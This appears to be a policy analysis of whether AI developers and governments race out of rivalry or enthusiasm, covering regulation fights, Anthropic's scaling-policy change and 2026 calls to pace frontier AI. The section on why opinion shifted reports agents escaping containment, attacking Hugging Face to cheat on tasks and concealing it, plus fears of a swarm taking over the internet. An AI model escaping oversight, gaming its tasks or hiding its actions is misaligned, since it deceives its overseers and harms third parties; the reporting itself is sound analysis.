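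| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | The survival of the free world was at stake | Started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion |

One intelligence official who heard Altman's claim later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The other rows are weaker evidence. The Pentagon might have hired Palantir and Scale AI anyway, and an investor who expects a boom can reasonably bet on it. Zuckerberg had also cited China when he testified before the Senate in 2018.

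Some of the most influential people promoting the idea had no product to sell. Two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes. The foundation, since renamed, is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses.

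Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each concluded that beating China required the policy that suited its business, though both may have been sincere.

### The government's reasons

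The US government's early reasons were mostly about competition with China. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended spending five times as much on AI for defence. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. After ChatGPT was released, some administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could dominate the others permanently.

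*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Altman had made the same comparison in 2015, about his own proposal, and in 2017, about China's supposed programme.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with the slogan "Winning the Race" on its cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The first line describes a race to achieve "global dominance" in AI. The plan also promises that victory will bring a golden age of human flourishing, with new medicines and new industries. People would want new medicines even if China did no AI research, so this part endorses AI for its benefits. But the plan presents those benefits as a prize for winning, which makes the two reasons hard to separate.

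The administration also meant something different by the race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China, a decision that is easier to explain if it wanted market share than if it expected the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the world.

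Biden's officials had cited the AI race to justify withholding chips, while Trump's cited it to justify selling them and removing regulations. You can therefore infer little about what an official wants to do from their use of the word "race".

The reasons given for building AI changed from fear to promised prosperity when the government changed. Different people were speaking, so this is closer to a selection effect than to the same people coming to endorse the technology.

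### Is China racing to superintelligence?

There is some evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models. In its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government says the country will explore ways to develop general AI.

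Most of the public evidence points the other way:

- China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems.
- The country's top planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.
- The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.
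- Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.
- Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI will need a body to learn from the physical world.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This is probably right, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Public plans can leave out secret programmes, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Chinese companies may also be spending less because American export controls have left them short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it would make little sense for them to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer chips and less money. If so, the controls may be part of the reason China isn't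 racing, and its priorities could change if it got the chips.

American talk of an AI race could also help start one. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's complaint, but it matches the effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had warned of.

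Even if China is racing, it isn't obvious how much a small lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would give a country military domination when that also requires factories, energy and allies. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen assumes a three-year gap, but in early 2025 he counted a Chinese company among those near the frontier.

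The best reply is that AI has begun to help build better AI, which might extend a lead from months to years. Amodei said in September 2026 that this was happening across the industry. But he also thinks this process could move too fast for people to keep control of the systems, so the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* about rushing to build a decisive technology applies here too.

### How much did the balance change?

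Altman meets the first two parts of the test better than anyone else in the AI record. In 2015 he cited a rival as a reason to build AI while publicly expressing fear of the technology, and he later praised it for reasons that don't depend on a rival. The main doubt is how reluctant he ever was, since he had a hopeful mission ready within a month.

Amodei doesn't meet the first part. He says he entered the field out of hope, and China became prominent in his public arguments later, much as it did in Zuckerberg's. Anthropic's published reasons did become more hopeful between 2023 and 2024, but in 2026 he returned to the dangers and gave them more space than before.

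The strongest sign of a real change in Altman is that he kept pushing to build AI after his original reason for doing so had weakened. He had wanted to keep Google from being the first and only company with advanced AI. By early 2025, by Amodei's count, three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, so Google was no longer on course to have the technology to itself. OpenAI did not treat this as a reason to slow down. That September, Altman announced that he wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and called it potentially "the coolest and most important infrastructure project ever".

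## What has happened to the willingness to accept limits on AI?

Between 2023 and early 2026, several leading AI companies dropped or opposed the kinds of safety limits they had once offered or asked for. From June 2026 their leaders began to ask for ways to slow the whole industry, and in September the heads of four of the largest American developers agreed that it should slow down. By December OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their models, mostly by weeks, but no agreement yet bound all the companies.

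### What each motive predicts

Based on the two-player example at the start, we would expect a company that builds AI only because its rivals will build it to refuse a unilateral limit but welcome one that its rivals also accept. A company that endorses AI for its own sake would resist both kinds of limit if its endorsement were strong enough.

The second prediction is weaker for most of the limits proposed in 2026, because they would slow AI down without stopping it. Suppose an enthusiast expects 50 years of benefits from AI, with a 10% chance that a catastrophe prevents them all. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 50 = 45 years. A one-year delay leaves 49 years of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk below about 8.2%, because 0.918 × 49 is also about 45. An enthusiast who is frightened enough should therefore want some delay even without a rival. Attitudes to a ban or a long pause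 are better evidence of endorsement than attitudes to a short delay.

Whether a limit is unilateral also depends on which rival a company is worried about. A law that covers every American developer is a conditional limit if the rival is Google, but a unilateral one if the rival is China.

### From licences to a light touch

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. On 8 May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released their models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He now wanted a light federal framework.

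Altman's public enthusiasm for AI grew over the same two years, which fits a turn to endorsement. But OpenAI's competition had also changed. In 2023 a licensing law would have bound all of its main competitors, whereas by May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best American models. Altman's earlier support for regulation may also have been weaker than it sounded, because in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk.

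In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than most. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Other opponents warned that it would help China take the lead. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

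The bill would have covered any large developer doing business in California, so fear of falling behind American rivals was a poor reason to oppose it. Fear of falling behind China was a better reason, although a safety plan costs little compared with a $100 million training run.

Elon Musk, who comes closest to what the first prediction describes, supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all leading developers for a verifiable pause of at least six months. That July he announced xAI, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it was realistic. He has since kept building AI while supporting limits that would apply to everyone. His record may also reflect self-interest, since a pause in 2023 would have helped a latecomer catch up.

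California did pass a milder law in 2025, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Several companies were already publishing such plans voluntarily, and neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI.

### A weapons pledge and political money

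In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It removed that pledge on 4 February 2025. In a post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it. This fits the first prediction, since Google gave up a unilateral limit and cited rivals. It is weak evidence about endorsement, because a reluctant company might have done the same, and the Pentagon is also a large customer.

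The industry's political spending is more revealing, because it targeted laws that would also bind competitors. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Meta set up its own funds. The donors argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

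Lobbying also swayed the White House. In May 2026 President Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had considered certain, after technology leaders argued against it. Fortune (2026) notes that more than 60 of his own supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

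### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the industry's best-known unilateral limit, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do if its models reached certain levels of ability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and would delay training or release if they weren't ready.

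The company replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. The new policy lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and separately lists more ambitious ones that it thinks the whole industry needs (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outsiders will review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that biological risks were low, but couldn't show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And although the company had managed the earlier safeguards alone at reasonable cost, some of those needed for later models might be impossible for one company, since researchers at the RAND Corporation had found that nobody could yet protect a model against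 the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy and is married to Anthropic's president, had been pressing for the change for about a year. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, explains that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim of such policies. He thought that securing models against foreign governments within two years would mean stopping work, perhaps for years, and that this would be a mistake while others carried on.

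Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the promise binding, and that some people had chosen jobs because of it. If the company had meant the promise to depend on its rivals, it could have written that into the policy. Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always stated that Anthropic might revise it in that situation.

Anthropic's behavior matches the first prediction about a reluctant company almost exactly. It dropped a limit that bound it alone, once that limit looked like a serious disadvantage, and went on recommending the same limit for everyone. Two of Karnofsky's remarks fit the prediction less well. He said he didn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is how a reluctant builder should see it. He also said he was excited about the new policy, while many others accepted it with regret. But he was excited because he thought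 the policy would reduce risk more effectively, which isn't the same as being enthusiastic about AI.

### Asking for brakes

Less than four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that this was because AI systems might soon design their own successors with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, Anthropic's proposal depended on a global system that could verify that states and companies were slowing down, because otherwise the less cautious ones would use the time to catch up.

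The programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard thought Anthropic could start a slowdown by itself. Willison (2026) quotes his suggestion that the lab with the best model should stop using it to research more advanced AI, but give everyone else access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That isn't quite right, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. But it was fair to suggest this to a company that wanted a slowdown while using its own best model to speed up its research.

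That same month, the government also imposed delays. Kahn (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users for two weeks, and that OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By mid-July, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had each published detailed proposals for regulation, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found remarkably similar.

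*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to check for cheating. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They explained that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone.

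A group of purely reluctant builders could have written most of this, but the statement opens with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future", and its request is one that both people who want AI very much and people who wish nobody had invented it could support. Critics complained that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) gives some credit to this complaint and to charges of naivety about China.

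Mark Zuckerberg, who had praised his own technology from the start, took a different line that summer. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing, and described a future of shared abundance. This is close to the position an enthusiast would take under the second prediction. But Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, so views within Meta differed.

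### Four companies agree

In August OpenAI slowed the development of its next model, Astra, after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced progress on safety. The same week, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios said the two companies seemed to have swapped roles.

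By early September, some of the industry's most senior people sounded desperate for a way out of the race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

On 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
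2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The parts of the plan that would slow AI were all conditional. The evaluators don't slow AI by themselves, but they make it possible to verify later promises, and a conditional limit requires that verification.

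For the third step, Amodei suggested first banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Countries could then agree to test models before release and, hardest of all, to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compared this to treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is helpful but too optimistic, because nobody can yet count improvements to an AI model from outside the way satellites could count missile silos.

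Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Google's leadership joined them within a day.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block models that proved unsafe. Her proposal is close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. In September 2026 Altman said he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

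Later that month OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

### The case against pacing

The US government's main objection was competition with China. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead the biggest risk in AI (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

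If Bessent is right, even a small chance of falling behind is worse than a considerable risk of accidents, and an American slowdown that China doesn't join would be reckless. His argument is stronger against national laws than against an agreement with China, although a badly verified agreement could also end up slowing only the United States. He also assumes that an American lead would be safe for Americans, which the companies building the models had begun to doubt.

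Bessent didn't oppose every slowdown. In October, when an interviewer told him that AI executives feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted "safe acceleration" and thought the laboratories should take responsibility. So the companies were asking the government to coordinate a slowdown, but it was telling them to slow down by themselves.

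The White House followed Bessent's approach in its own agreement with the industry. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

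Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A government racing only out of fear should have been more interested in a mutual limit, though it might also have doubted that anyone could verify one.

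David Sacks, who was the president's lead adviser on AI and now advises him informally, has accused Anthropic's leaders of having a "regulatory capture agenda", according to the Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. He means that they want rules that will protect them from competitors. After Amodei's September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

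Safety rules can protect big companies. A $10 million test adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. Amodei's plan is aimed at the leading developers, though, and a speed limit on the most advanced models would constrain the leader at least as much as anyone. The accusation would be more convincing if the rules fell mainly on companies far behind the leaders. Three of Anthropic's largest competitors also agreed with Amodei, although all four companies could gain by keeping newcomers out.

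The third objection was legal. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The suit may fail, since companies can agree in public that something would be desirable without agreeing to do it. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back better products, and customers can't easily tell a safety pact from a cartel. The law lets a company slow down on its own, but reluctant competitors should refuse to do that and should instead want limits that apply to them only if their rivals accept them too. The law discourages such conditional limits, which is why Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver.

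### What had slowed by December?

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, described the most specific delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if necessary.

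Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Howard suggested a longer wait in June, with the condition that everyone else should have access.

| When in 2026 | What slowed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic disabled Mythos for two weeks | US government |
| June | OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
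| August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | OpenAI |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| From November | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point if the gap is three months, since six weeks is nearly half of that. But six weeks is a small part of the extra "year or two" that he had said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

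The 14-day wait is much weaker. Amodei himself recommended that a law start with 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the difference in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone this by 84 days.

Even that overstates the delay, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when Anthropic's researchers can carry on with their older models. If a new model let them work twice as fast as they could with no AI, 14 days without it would set them back by at most seven days, or 42 days over six generations. Waits of 60 to 90 days would set them back by at most 180 to 270 days over six generations.

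METR, an independent assessor, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). If AI speeds up the rest of the industry by a similar amount, delays of a few weeks won't return the pace to what it was a year earlier.

None of the delays in the table came from an agreement between rivals. Contrary to the first prediction, the companies accepted a few short unilateral limits, while the conditional ones remained proposals. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and a company may have its own reasons for holding back a model that is insecure or disobeys its users. The companies also had no conditional limit available to accept.

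Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full stop are better evidence. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A builder who was only reluctant would call a pause infeasible but not undesirable. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A verified global pause would remove the first reason, which is competitive necessity, but not the second.

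This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June, since someone can want the option of a pause without wanting to use it. But it shows that endorsement affects how strict a limit Amodei would accept. His enthusiasm is compatible with slowing down but much less compatible with stopping.

Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever their rivals do. Scott Alexander had taken the other side of this argument over unilateral stopping in November. Few people who wanted less regulation supported Amodei's ideas either, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

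### Why did opinion shift in 2026?

The leaders were as enthusiastic about AI's benefits as before, so a loss of enthusiasm can't explain why they became more willing to discuss limits.

New evidence of danger explains much of the change in willingness to accept limits on AI. In the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the tasks they had been given, and concealed what they were doing. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents. In February, Anthropic had complained that its evidence was too ambiguous to convince anyone, but the new evidence was much clearer.

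Amodei says two things changed his mind, the Hugging Face attack and how fast AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. This is a reasonable case of learning from results, and it meets the first section's standard that views should reverse when the results are bad.

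The incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic made its June proposal before the companies disclosed them. On 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described those disclosures as recent news. The prospect of recursive self-improvement was already the main reason for accepting limits in June and July.

Public alarm probably affected the timing of the September statements. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the danger of AI a national story on September 8, and Amodei published his essay four days later, though Berkowitz doubts that it was a direct response. Altman and Musk replied too quickly to have done much new thinking, but both had said similar things before. According to The AI Report, Altman suggested in July that OpenAI might need to slow down to give society time "to harden around these new capability levels".

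Elections gave companies another reason to propose limits of their own. The midterms were in November, and polls showed that most Americans, including most Republicans, feared AI's effect on jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a pause. A company that expects Congress to act may prefer to propose a moderate law before a strict one passes. This doesn't explain why Anthropic announced further delays at the end of November, after the vote, although the new Congress had not yet taken office.

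The effect of the share offerings is harder to judge. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI by July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and AI shares fell in the days after the September statements. Companies therefore had a reason to keep quiet about slowing down. OpenAI nevertheless postponed its offering, citing safety. Anthropic went ahead, and Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The shares were up about 8% early that day, so either investors didn't mind a six-week delay or they were reacting to something else.

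Warnings can also serve as advertising, because a model that might take over the internet sounds powerful. But a company that only wanted to advertise had no need to postpone its next model.

### Does talk of a race lower support for regulation?

No survey experiment seems to have tested whether framing AI development as a race makes people less willing to regulate it. This is a serious gap, because opponents of regulation have relied on this framing since at least 2018, and nobody knows how well it works on voters.

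Race framing has not prevented demand for limits on AI. By September 2026 state legislators were proposing restrictions on data centres at a record rate, despite warnings from Trump and Bessent about China. Support for limits might have been higher without those warnings. Race framing may also mainly persuade officials, who feel responsible for national security, and have less effect on people worried about their jobs or electricity bills.

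An inexpensive experiment could answer part of this question. Researchers would give all participants the same description of AI's risks, add a passage about the race with China for a random half, and then ask everyone about two limits, one that applied only to American companies and one that China had also verifiably accepted. If race framing works through competitive necessity, it should reduce support for the first limit and leave support for the second about the same. If it reduces support for both, people may be coming to value winning for its own sake.

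### The predictions against the record

| Type of limit | Moved only by necessity | Endorses AI for itself | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended unilateral promise | Refuses | Refuses | Google and Anthropic dropped theirs |
| Unilateral delay of a few weeks | Refuses, unless it costs little | Refuses, unless frightened | OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted some |
| Law covering all American developers | Accepts, unless the main rival is foreign | Resists strict laws | Altman asked for licences in 2023, opposed prior approval in 2025 and welcomed federal standards in 2026, while Anthropic backed a power to block unsafe models |
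| Verified slowdown that includes rivals | Welcomes | May accept if frightened | Four leaders supported slowing down, but no such agreement was on offer |
| Verified pause that includes rivals | Welcomes | Resists | Musk signed a call for one in 2023, and Amodei called pausing undesirable in 2026 |
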